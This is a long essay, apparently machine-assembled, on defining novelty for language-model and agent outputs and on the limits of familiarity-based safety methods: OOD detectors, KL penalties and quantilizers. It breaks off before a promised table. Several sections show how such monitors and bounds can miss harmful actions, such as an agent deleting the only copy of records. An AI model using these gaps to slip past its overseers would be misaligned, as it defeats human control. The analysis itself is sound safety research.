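# What counts as a new output when almost every long AI output is unprecedented

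## Why almost every long output is new, and three senses of "new"

In machine learning, a case is *in distribution* when it is typical of the cases a system learned from, and *out of distribution*, or OOD, when it is not. The distinction matters for safety because a system that behaved well on the cases its developers checked may behave badly on others. Many safety proposals therefore try to keep AI systems close to familiar cases, or to stop them when they move beyond those cases. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases is usually clear enough to use for a system that sorts pictures, but it is much harder to find for one that writes text and code or carries out long tasks on a computer.

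A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by choosing one token at a time from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. It learns those probabilities from its *training data*. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and later training uses smaller sets of examples and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An *agent* is a language model with tools, so some of what it writes runs as commands.

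One participant in an online forum on AI safety asked what "out of distribution" could mean for a language model. For an image classifier that has seen only breeds of dog, a picture of a cat is clearly out of distribution, because the classifier has no right answer to give. A language model never meets a token that is missing from its vocabulary, so only the order of the tokens can be unfamiliar, and unfamiliar order seems to do little harm. The commenter defined a "fnurzle" as a pink, round, noisy, corrugated, sparkly glass object two and a half inches across, and asked a model what would happen to one dropped in a living room. The model answered that it would probably shatter and that the pieces might scatter or roll, depending on the floor. Almost certainly nobody had written that description before, and anyone who doubts this can add more adjectives. The only inputs that seemed out of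 distribution to the commenter were bizarre ones, such as the word "transom" written 1,700 times and followed by a question mark.

Experimenters have the same problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of where language models stop generalising, acknowledges that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for a model with so much pretraining. The study therefore trained a model from scratch, character by character, on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and then put typos into a chosen share of the words. Those typos were clearly new to the model. Nobody can identify new inputs this clearly for a model trained on the whole web.

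### The counting argument

We can show by arithmetic that a long text is new. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair choice between two options carries one bit, and a fair choice among four carries two. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon proved that when a source has $H$ bits of uncertainty per symbol, a long run of $N$ symbols behaves as though there were just $2^{HN}$ possible sequences, each with probability $2^{-HN}$. These are the *typical* sequences. The total probability of all the others shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

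Suppose a language model has 2 bits of uncertainty per token. It then has about $2^{2n}$ typical texts of $n$ tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or about $2^{44}$, has at most one $n$-token passage per starting point, so it holds at most about $2^{44}$ passages of any given length. The number of typical texts exceeds that once $n$ passes about 22, roughly the length of a sentence. At 100 tokens, a short paragraph, there are $2^{200}$ typical texts. Even if every 100-token passage in the corpus were one of them, the chance that a given output matches a passage by coincidence would be at most about $2^{44}/2^{200}$, or $10^{-47}$.

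This assumes that the uncertainty stays near 2 bits throughout, and that a match means the same tokens in the same order. It also applies Shannon's theorem to a source that does not quite fit it, since a language model's statistics change with everything it has already written. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) resolves most of this second problem by proving that in any long text a model generates, the average surprise per token converges to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew those tokens. The proof does not require stable statistics, but it does require a minimum probability (say $10^{-10}$) for any token the model can choose. The entropy in this result is specific to each text, and can differ a great deal from one text to the next.

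Two bits per token is a fair figure for some writing and too high for other kinds. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, whose base-2 logarithm is the uncertainty in bits. On story writing, the branching factor for one series of model checkpoints fell from 4.05 (2 bits) to 2.17 (1.1 bits) after training on instructions and human preferences. On science and mathematics exam questions, with cautious sampling settings, it was between 1.23 and 1.31 (0.3 to 0.4 bits) for instruction-trained and reasoning models. These lower figures move the crossing point from 22 tokens to about 40 for the stories and to between 110 and 150 for the exam answers. A one-line exam answer may well have appeared before, but the chance that a worked answer of 500 tokens has appeared before is about $10^{-32}$, even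 at 0.3 bits per token.

The size of the corpus hardly matters by comparison. At 2 bits per token, doubling the corpus moves the crossing by half a token. The Pythia models, built for studying training, were trained on 300 billion tokens. Another open family in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) went from 7 to 18 trillion between versions, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion for a recent model. One could also compare an output with everything a company's systems have handled. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) announcement put the company's traffic at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 38 quadrillion a year at that rate.

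| Body of past text | Crossing at 2 bits per token | At 1.1 bits | At 0.3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens (Pythia) | 19 tokens | 35 | 127 |
| 15 trillion tokens (the illustration) | 22 | 40 | 146 |
| 38 quadrillion tokens (a year of Google's traffic) | 28 | 50 | 184 |

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that coincidental matches become rarer as the text gets longer. The study used 5,000 Wikipedia passages that postdate the training of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus. The model was given 50 tokens of each passage and continued with its most probable token at every step. The exact matches were used to calculate a false-positive rate, a slightly cautious estimate of how often the model reproduces text it cannot have memorised. The rate was 1.84% for the next 10 tokens and 0.04% for the next 50. The 50-token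 figure rests on a single match, which turned out to come from text the model had trained on.

### Memorised text, and why low probability will not do

The same model did better on passages from its training data, with 7.54% at 10 tokens and 0.74% at 50. Models do copy some text word for word, and the counting argument fails for that text because it assumes steady uncertainty. Mudireddy and colleagues fed Llama 3.1 8B an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* and found an average uncertainty of 0.11 bits per token, with roughly 99% of the probability on the correct next token. At 99% per token, a run of 100 tokens comes out right more than a third of the time. Boilerplate is similar, because the training data contains many copies of a software licence or a standard contract clause, and convention leaves the writer almost no choices anyway. How much text a model copies depends partly on how it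 was trained. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with selected tokens left out of the objective. The model's recall of the test books stayed at the level of unrelated texts, however often it had seen them.

A low probability under the model is not enough to make an output new, because at 2 bits per token every typical text of 100 tokens has a probability of about $2^{-200}$, whether it is dull or startling. The most probable text is also not a sample of normal behaviour. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains this with a bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions, where the density is highest at the centre but almost every sample lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. The 1,700 transoms are probably a textual example. After a few dozen repeats, a model will predict the next one with near certainty, so the text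 is highly probable but still bizarre.

Dividing by length gives *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is, per token, under a given model. This is more useful because it can distinguish one source from another. For Llama 3.1 8B, an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by a ChatGPT model both had perplexities several standard deviations above what the model's entropy predicted. But perplexity can't distinguish between the model's own long outputs. By the theorem, nearly all of them have about the perplexity that the model's entropy predicts, whatever they are about. In the experiment, this was true even of some long samples that were repetitive and ungrammatical. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet made typicality work for judging a single sample from a general distribution.

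When a probability score separates two bodies of text, the difference may be one of style. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) compared existing answers to a set of problems with answers the models wrote themselves. A few outlier tokens determined whether an answer fitted a model's own distribution, and the paper traces such differences to conjunctions and transitional words, which a safety team is unlikely to care much about.

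### Familiar compared with what, and in which respects

Calling an output new leaves two things unspecified. The first is the *reference distribution*, the past cases the output is compared with. These could be the pretraining data, the safety-training data, the record of earlier deployment, or the model's own usual output. A request in a minor language might be ordinary in the pretraining data but very rare in the safety-training data. The safety-training data is the relevant comparison if the concern is whether the model will still refuse.

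The other is the *feature map*, a rule that turns an output into the properties used to compare it with others, such as its word sequences, its meaning or its effects. An output is in distribution when its properties under a stated feature map are typical of the reference distribution. Extreme maps are useless because almost every long output is out of distribution if the map keeps the exact string, and hardly any output is if the map keeps only the fact that the output is English text.

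Researchers choose feature maps all the time, often without using the term. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that read images and text together, builds its OOD cases using semantic rules: objects that are not the main subject of the picture, unusual variants, and pictures that clash with their category. Programmers do much the same when they call a new TypeScript application "in distribution" for a coding model, although no one has written that code before. They mean that the task resembles many tasks the model has trained on. They rarely say how close the resemblance must be, and a claim that two tasks are 80% similar is meaningless without a measure of similarity. *At the Edge of Understanding* applies the term "OOD" to typos, differences in language style, and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), although these are unusual in quite different ways.

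### Freeing disk space

Suppose an operator asks an agent to free disk space on a server, and the agent writes a short script that finds log files older than thirty days, compresses them and deletes the originals. Administrators have written that script thousands of times, but this agent picks its own variable names and comments, so the exact string has never existed before. The output has *surface novelty*, meaning that the string, or its word or token sequences, are absent from the reference distribution. Replacing the names and comments with the usual ones would remove the novelty without changing what the script does.

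Suppose instead that the agent notices millions of nearly identical files and works out a way of storing them that nobody has used. This is *semantic novelty*, meaning that the content, idea or method is absent from the reference distribution, however the agent words it. The method would still be new if the script were translated into another programming language. If it works, the operator sees the same effect as after every earlier clean-up, with more free space and all the files still there. A reviewer still has reason to look harder at this script than at the log script, since nobody has a record of how the method fails.

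Or the agent runs a standard command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Deleting old folders is a common way to free space, but earlier deletions removed files that somebody could replace, and this folder holds the only copy of some records. This deletion has *consequence novelty*, meaning that its effects on its environment are unlike those of earlier outputs.

The same command would have been harmless on a machine with a backup, so a feature map that takes only the command as input must give both runs the same score. To separate them, a map has to include the state of the machine. Some of that state will be in the *trajectory*, the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations during the task, but some may be missing, for instance if the agent never checked whether a backup existed.

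Whether a consequence is new also depends on the reference distribution. Losing the only copy of something is common in the history of computing and is new only relative to this agent's earlier runs. Consequence novelty is also distinct from harm, because a new consequence can be good and an agent can repeatedly cause the same kind of damage.

### A new sample and a shifted distribution

A model's distribution of outputs can also shift while each output stays unremarkable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in playful metaphors. One "little goblin" is harmless, and a filter on single answers would have had no grounds to block it. Suppose the word had appeared in 1 answer in 10,000 before the rise and 2.75 in 10,000 after it. A single answer containing "goblin"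 is weak evidence of a change, because the old model wrote such answers too. Over 100,000 answers, though, the expected count goes from 10 to 27.5, and the change is easy to detect.

More commonly, a model's outputs are new while its distribution stays the same. A model that nobody has altered since yesterday will write many unprecedented paragraphs today. The standard measure of change in a distribution is *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, in bits or nats (a unit based on natural logarithms). It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same output. KL divergence is defined for a pair of distributions, so it can't be calculated for a single paragraph.

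OpenAI traced the goblins to a training reward that favoured creature metaphors under an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. But during training the habit also grew, by nearly the same proportion, in samples without the personality, and some of the model's outputs mentioning goblins went into later training data. Goblins were therefore becoming more common in the reference distribution itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats such feedback loops as normal for deployed language models: their outputs influence users, users adapt their prompts, and automated evaluators shape the next round of data. It counts changes in goals and forms of interaction, as well as inputs, as shift. A comparison with "earlier deployment" therefore needs to specify a date,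 because a slow drift will look familiar at every step if the baseline moves with it.

### Safety methods that lean on familiarity

A *familiarity-based safety strategy* is any method that tries to make a system safe by keeping it near known behaviour, or by stopping or asking for help when it departs from that behaviour. Developers can train a system towards a goal while penalising its KL divergence from a *base policy*, the trusted or imitative behaviour they want it to stay close to. They can have it sample actions from known behaviour, perhaps from the better-scoring part, instead of searching for the single best action. The system can hand over to a person when a case looks unfamiliar. A separate program, an *OOD detector*, can also score how much each input or output differs from the reference distribution and flag the anomalies.

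Each of these needs a feature map, which somebody has to choose. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) surveys guardrails, the programs that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Nvidia's guardrail NeMo uses a feature map based on meaning. It turns a user's prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then finds the nearest of its stored example requests. Only one of the six software packages the survey compares has a check for out-of-distribution cases.

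If the agent on the server asks for help whenever its next script has no exact precedent, it will ask about nearly every long script, including the one that tidies the logs. If it compares scripts by meaning instead, it will ask about the new storage method and run the log script without asking. It will also run the deletion without asking, because "delete an old folder" is as familiar as anything in the data. A penalty for leaving the base policy will miss the deletion too if the base policy would often have run that command. To catch the deletion, the features have to include what is in the folder and whether another copy exists.

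## Formal arguments about which features to use

Someone has to choose the features, because two ways of avoiding the choice have been proved not to work. One is to count everything an output has in common with past cases. The other is to learn the distribution of past cases so accurately that unusual outputs stand out as improbable.

### Counting what two things have in common

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972; French translation, Goodman, 2020) that calling two things similar tells us nothing until we say in what respect, because any two things are alike in some respect. He applied this to actions as well as objects. Someone told to "do that again" may fairly ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same dance movement. Likewise, an agent told to repeat last week's clean-up could run the same commands or free the same amount of space,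 and on a different server those may be very different jobs.

Goodman was equally critical of the hope that the future will resemble the past, because it always will in some way. If you plot a few measurements of a material's pressure and volume, some curve will pass through them and the next point, wherever it falls. Suppose an agent has deleted a hundred old folders without trouble, and all of them had backups. This record fits both "deleting old folders is safe" and "deleting old folders that have a backup is safe". The two rules give different answers only for the next folder, which has no backup.

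Goodman's best-known example is the made-up word "grue". An emerald is grue if somebody examined it before a certain date and found it green, or if nobody examined it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) traced this preference for "green" over "grue" to similarity, since two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones when only one of the grue ones is green. But Quine also thought that a general notion of similarity had dubious scientific standing.

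Satosi Watanabe made this point mathematically with the *ugly duckling theorem*. We can illustrate it with three outputs from the server: the script that compresses old logs, the script with the new storage method, and the command that deletes the only copy of some records. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each output. There are $2^3 = 8$ ways to assign true or false to the three outputs, so if we ignore differences of wording, there are eight possible predicates.

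| Predicate | Log script | Storage script | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| frees disk space | yes | yes | yes |
| leaves every file recoverable | yes | yes | no |
| uses a well-known method | yes | no | yes |
| is either untried or destructive | no | yes | yes |
| compresses old logs | yes | no | no |
| uses an untried method | no | yes | no |
| destroys the only copy of something | no | no | yes |
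| frees no disk space | no | no | no |

Any two of the three outputs share exactly two predicates. The log script and the storage script both free space and leave every file recoverable, while the log script and the deletion both free space and use a well-known method. By this count, the log script is no closer to the harmless storage script than to the destructive command. Goodman gives the same example with seven properties, leaving out the one that nothing has. With $n$ distinguishable objects there are $2^n$ predicates, and any pair shares $2^{n-2}$ of them, because a predicate true of both members can be true or false of each of the other $n-2$ objects. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a single theorem that covers both the grue puzzle and the ugly duckling.

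Counting only real properties, and so excluding ones like "is either untried or destructive", may not make some pairs of things more alike than others. Blumson tried several ways of doing this in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*. On the full list, any two things share a third of the properties that either one has. Dropping the properties that nothing has leaves the figure at a third. Keeping only the most specific properties makes it zero for every pair. The philosopher David Armstrong's theory, which allows properties joined by "and" but rules out those built with "or" or "not", also makes it zero, because it turns out to give each thing only one property.

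Blumson's own solution keeps all the properties and gives them different weights. Somebody then has to supply the weights, and Goodman doubted that any fixed set would work. Which bags at an airport check-in desk are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about where they are going.

I don't think this makes similarity useless, as Goodman sometimes seemed to suggest.

 
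Once the purpose fixes the features and their weights, similarity can be perfectly precise. The psychologist Amos Tversky's contrast model, for example, scores the likeness of $a$ to $b$ as

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are their sets of features, $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The separate weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are useful for judging novelty. An output can be new because it has a feature that past cases lacked, or because it lacks one that they all had, such as a backup, and a safety team may care more about one than the other. But the formula leaves $f$ and all three weights to the team.

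### Why a perfect density model is not enough

An engineer could try to avoid listing features by fitting a probability density to past cases and flagging new cases where the density is low. When such detectors fail, people usually suspect a poor fit. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) rules out that explanation by assuming that the engineer knows the true density exactly.

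They start from a principle. We can record the same object in different ways without losing any information, as when we give a point's position by distance and angle instead of by horizontal and vertical coordinates. Whether the object is an anomaly shouldn't depend on which record we keep. A classifier with unlimited data and capacity meets this standard, but a density doesn't. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so stretching the space spreads the same probability more thinly. If an invertible map $f$ sends each point $x$ to a new point $y$, the change-of-variables formula is

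$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}.$$

$J_f(x)$ is the matrix of $f$'s derivatives at $x$, and the denominator measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

Suppose a script frees a fraction $x$ of a disk, and the true density of $x$ is $2x$. The density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $x = 0.1$, so a script that frees a tenth of the disk looks nine times as unusual as one that frees nine tenths. Recording $x^2$ instead loses no information, because its square root is $x$. This map stretches the line by a factor of $2x$ at each point, so the density becomes $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere and neither script looks unusual. Recording $x^4$ stretches the line by a factor of $4x^3$, so the density becomes 50 for the script that frees a tenth and about 0.62 for the one that frees nine tenths. The script that frees nine tenths now looks 81 times as unusual as the other.

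The map $x^2$ flattens the density because it is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value no larger than $x$. In many dimensions, replacing each coordinate in turn by its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it produces a uniform distribution over a cube, provided that the original density is positive throughout a convex region. Every point in the cube then has the same density, so points can't be told apart by a density threshold or by a typicality test, which checks whether a point's log density is close to the average.

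Le Lan and Dinh went further and proved that changing a single coordinate can give the points almost any positive scores. Requiring the new representation to follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't prevent this either, because in two or more dimensions a continuous invertible map can swap the densities of any two interior points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

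The proof shows that detectors succeed only when the representation happens to suit the user's idea of an anomaly. It doesn't show that they fail on real data, which nobody scrambles like this in practice. In one example, a few white pixels lie among thousands of nearly black ones. A person picks out the white ones at once, but they occupy such a small region of colour space that their density matches that of the black ones, and the density methods flag a particular dark grey instead.

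A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. The engineer then has to choose which density to divide by, which amounts to guessing where anomalies come from.

Embeddings are continuous, so the result applies to any detector that fits a density to them. Stretching one axis of the embedding can change which texts look rare and which stored example is nearest to a new text. Le Lan and Dinh point out that this problem remains even when a representation keeps only the information relevant to the task and each axis stands for something meaningful. Real strings give isolated points in the embedding space, so for text the density between those points also depends on how the engineer chooses to smooth it.

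A string of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and renaming every token doesn't change that probability. There is no stretching factor, so this proof gives no reason to dismiss perplexity. Someone still has to choose what to count as one item. Le Lan and Dinh mention the choices of how to cut a text into tokens, whether to reduce words to their dictionary forms, and which language to use. If people can phrase a warning in a thousand equally likely ways, each phrasing has a thousandth of the probability of the warning itself.

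### What a feature map does to KL divergence

Adding up the phrasings of a warning is a small example of applying a feature map. The *data processing inequality* limits what any such map can do to the distance between two distributions. If $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over outputs and $T$ is a fixed map, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T(P)\,\|\,T(Q)) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The map from outputs to effects may involve chance, as when a command succeeds nine times in ten, as long as the chances are the same for both distributions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that such a map can't increase the divergence. Let $P_{ij}$ be the chance that output $i$ has effect $j$. By the log-sum inequality, pooling the outputs that lead to an effect can't increase that effect's contribution to the divergence. Before pooling, the contributions of all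 the effects add up to the original divergence, because each output's chances sum to 1.

Now suppose the agent on the server has three scripts to choose from. Scripts A and B are safe and have the same effect, and the third is harmful. The base policy chooses A and B with probability 0.49 each and the harmful script with probability 0.02.

| Policy | Script A | Script B | Harmful script | KL over scripts | KL over effects |
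|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Settled on A | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.68 nats | 0 |
| Riskier | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 nats | 0.30 nats |

The policy that has settled on script A is $0.98 \ln(0.98/0.49) = 0.68$ nats from the base policy, although its effects are the same. The riskier policy is $0.8 \ln(0.40/0.49) + 0.2 \ln(0.20/0.02) = 0.30$ nats away and does harm ten times as often. A limit of 0.5 nats, measured over scripts, would forbid the harmless change and allow the dangerous one.

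*Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the inequality from the chain rule for KL divergence, which also accounts for the missing 0.68 nats. Under this rule, the divergence over scripts equals the divergence over effects plus the average divergence among scripts with the same effect. For the policy that settled on A, all the divergence comes from the choice between A and B. The riskier policy keeps A and B equally likely, so that choice adds nothing to its divergence. A map that loses no information leaves the divergence unchanged. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) applies this to drawing $n$ answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Under its assumptions, the divergence from the base policy is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.40 nats for ten answers. The bound doesn't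 depend on what the score rewards, whether politeness or deleting files.

The inequality guarantees that effects can't drift further than outputs. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies it to AI systems that advise companies, where a KL limit on what the model writes also limits the actions it recommends. Park's formula for a choice between two options gives the KL divergence needed to reverse a recommendation. Raising an option's probability from 10% to 50% takes 0.51 nats, from 1% it takes 1.61, and from 0.1% it takes 2.76. In the server example, raising the harmful script's probability from 2% to 50% would take 1.27 nats. The next section discusses whether such limits make a good safety method.

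The guarantee depends on the map from outputs to effects staying fixed. Suppose script A was safe only because of the nightly backup, and the backup stops working. The base policy hasn't changed, so its distribution over scripts has zero divergence from the earlier one. But the policy now does harm with probability 0.51 instead of 0.02, and the distribution of its effects diverges from the earlier one by 1.31 nats. The inequality doesn't cover this case because it requires both distributions to pass through the same map.

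The inequality still holds if we compare both policies on the server without a backup, but it gives limited protection. The policy that settled on A now does harm every time, yet its effects are 0.67 nats from those of the base policy, just within the 0.68 nats that the scripts allow. Scripts A and B were equivalent only while the backup worked, so a measure that ignored the difference between them also ignored a real risk. The limit also only keeps the agent close to what the base policy would do on the changed server, where the base policy does harm half the time.

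### Comparing programs by what they do

For code, the obvious remedy of comparing programs by their behaviour and ignoring how they are written cannot work as a general procedure. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. "Behaves exactly like the approved log script" is such a property.

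No perfect checker can exist, because it would also solve the halting problem. For any program, one can write a script that first runs the program and then does exactly what the approved log script does. If the program finishes, the new script behaves like the approved one, but if the program runs forever, the new script never touches a log file. A checker that could always tell whether the two scripts behave alike could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

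The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, and it rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. Engineers can still prove that two particular scripts are equivalent, or use a restricted language in which the question is decidable. A checker can also answer "don't know", but treating all those scripts as new will flag harmless ones, and treating them as familiar will miss dangerous ones. Testing can also miss differences, since two scripts that agree on a thousand test folders may differ on the next one.

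Many of an operator's questions about a script are also narrower than the question of complete sameness. For example, anyone can find out whether a script will delete anything in the records folder within the next minute, on a particular machine in its current state, by running the script for a minute on an exact copy of that machine. But the answer holds only for that machine in that state, and if the script calls a remote server, the copy has to include the server too.

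### Bisimulation for trajectories

An agent's effects unfold over many steps, and a state can be dangerous because of what an ordinary action would do next. *Bisimulation* is a feature map that takes this into account. It treats two states as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. Written out, states $s$ and $t$ are equivalent if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$ of equivalent states,

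$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid t,a).$$

The definition refers to itself, because the classes depend on which states are equivalent. For a finite system, one can find the classes by grouping states whose immediate rewards all match, then splitting any group whose states have different probabilities of leading to each group, and repeating the second step until nothing splits.

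An agent might be asked to delete a folder that has a backup, or the same folder without one. It earns a small reward for freeing space and incurs a large penalty if a user later asks for a record that nobody can restore. Deleting either folder earns the same immediate reward, so the two starting states begin in the same group. The states after the deletion begin in different groups because only one of them risks the penalty. The next pass separates the starting states too, because the same command leads from them to different groups. Whether a backup exists is therefore a relevant feature even before the agent deletes anything. The variable names in a script are not, because they affect no reward. Replacing each state in a trajectory with its final group makes it possible to compare whole tasks by their consequences.

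This is close to what a safety team would want, but using it requires a lot of knowledge. The team has to know the full state, including whether a backup exists. It also needs the probability of each outcome of every action, including actions that no agent has tried. And the reward has to reflect whatever the team cares about. If the reward counts only the space freed, the map treats folders with and without a backup as the same, so it doesn't capture the loss of the records.

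Exact equality is also too strict for real systems, where two states might lead to the same outcome with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501. Researchers have therefore defined bisimulation distances, under which states are close if their rewards and transitions are close. Obtaining the probabilities is a harder problem, because a team will usually estimate them from past trajectories, and those estimates are least reliable in the unfamiliar states the team most wants to identify.

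### Are some features privileged?

All this might matter less if the world itself favoured certain features, as the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed it does. The slides for the Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* define an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. A full description of a gas would list the position and speed of every molecule, but someone at a distance can predict nearly everything that matters from a few numbers, such as its pressure and volume. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones.

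*Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of this idea precise. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for what different parts of a system have in common, and that one can also work out from the parts separately. The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent. A thermometer at either end can measure it, and once it is known, the molecules at one end carry almost no further information about those at the other. The paper shows that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that agents with different models of the world can translate the variable into each other's terms.

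If the hypothesis is right, it answers part of Goodman's objection, because the weights on features would come from the world instead of from whoever makes the comparison. It would also favour the kind of features that matter on the server. The names of a script's variables make no difference a week later, but the loss of the only copy of some records may affect people for years.

The proof applies only where natural latents exist, and how often they do is an empirical question. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes them. It also criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. Wentworth largely accepted one criticism, that several key claims lacked theoretical support. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against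 the hypothesis itself, and covers much of the same ground as an earlier post on how abstractions depend on the observer. Different AI models often learn similar features, but their training on much the same human text and photographs could explain this just as well.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, is basically right to reject the hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied that some overlap between human and AI concepts was likely. He thought an AI might well have a concept of electrons, but he expected less agreement about actions and what they make possible, and the least about concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand". In his view, human values depend heavily on such concepts. Other commenters doubted this, and one pointed out that a person could learn to predict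 an alien species' values without sharing its way of thinking.

This disagreement matters for measuring novelty. Almost any observer could agree on whether a file still exists, but whether the operator would have minded losing it depends on the operator. Even if the hypothesis were completely right, someone would still have to choose which natural features to use. A suitcase's weight and destination are both natural features, yet a pilot and a passenger sort the luggage differently.

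### Distance and direction

A feature map with several features can show in what ways an output differs from past cases, as well as how far it is from them. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural network models of the brain, argues that what matters is "How far out of distribution, and in what ways". It compares the training data to an island, using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the island's edge. If the network has trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, because it is surrounded by familiar cases but falls in a gap on one important dimension. If the network has trained on forks with three to five tines, a fork with six is in a bay, because it is familiar in most respects but beyond the data in one. A wooden fork with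 two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is out at sea.

The essay offers this as a loose analogy and reports no experiment, but the distinction is useful for agents. An agent that has cleaned small and large disks and now has to clean a medium one is in a lake, and will probably manage. The deletion without a backup is in a bay. It is ordinary except for one feature, which a single overall distance can easily hide.

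Suppose a detector tracks 100 independent features, each following a bell curve, and adds up the squares of their deviations, measured in standard deviations. An ordinary case scores about 100, give or take 14. If one feature is three standard deviations from its average and the rest are ordinary, the expected score is 108, well within the normal range. A deviation that large in a given feature occurs in only about 1 ordinary case in 370, but a detector that flagged it in any of the 100 features would flag about 24% of ordinary cases. To catch the missing backup without constant false alarms, someone has to decide in advance that backups matter more than most of the other features.

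## Safety guarantees that rest on familiarity

Some familiarity-based strategies come with a mathematical guarantee, usually that an agent will do little more harm than a base policy or a human supervisor would. Each guarantee depends on treating certain things as the same, such as two scripts, two situations, or the days before and after some event. If those things differ in a way that matters for safety, the guarantee fails or offers little protection.

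### Quantilizers and the size of one choice

An agent that looks for the highest-scoring action can do great damage if the score leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. The notice introduced a paper by Jessica Taylor on *quantilizers*, which optimise less. A quantilizer ranks by score the actions a base policy might take, keeps the best fraction $q$, and draws one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under the base policy.

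The kept actions had a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer makes each of them $1/q$ times as likely and drops the rest. If $\gamma(a)$ is the base policy's probability for action $a$, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is therefore at most $\gamma(a)/q$. Let $c(a)$ be the expected cost of the action, which is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

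A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. This holds for any kind of harm, including those nobody thought to put in the score. On the server, the base policy chose the harmful script 2% of the time. If that script scores highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses it 20% of the time, and an agent that always picks the top-scoring option chooses it every time.

The quantilizer's guarantee holds even if every script is new. Any group of outputs that has probability $p$ under the base policy has probability at most $p/q$ under the quantilizer, whether the outputs share a wording, a method or an effect. But the base policy has to be safe in the situation where the agent is working. Once the nightly backup has stopped, the base policy does harm 51% of the time, and ten times that is more than 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. The way people use the agent matters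 too. One trader's usual orders may be harmless, but they could move the market if ten thousand copies of a program place them at once.

The bound also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a task takes $T$ commands and the agent applies the rule to each one separately. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the server's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, but each choice can become up to $1/q$ times as likely, so the whole trajectory can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. The table shows this for $q = 0.1$ and a task of 50 commands with 40 tokens each.

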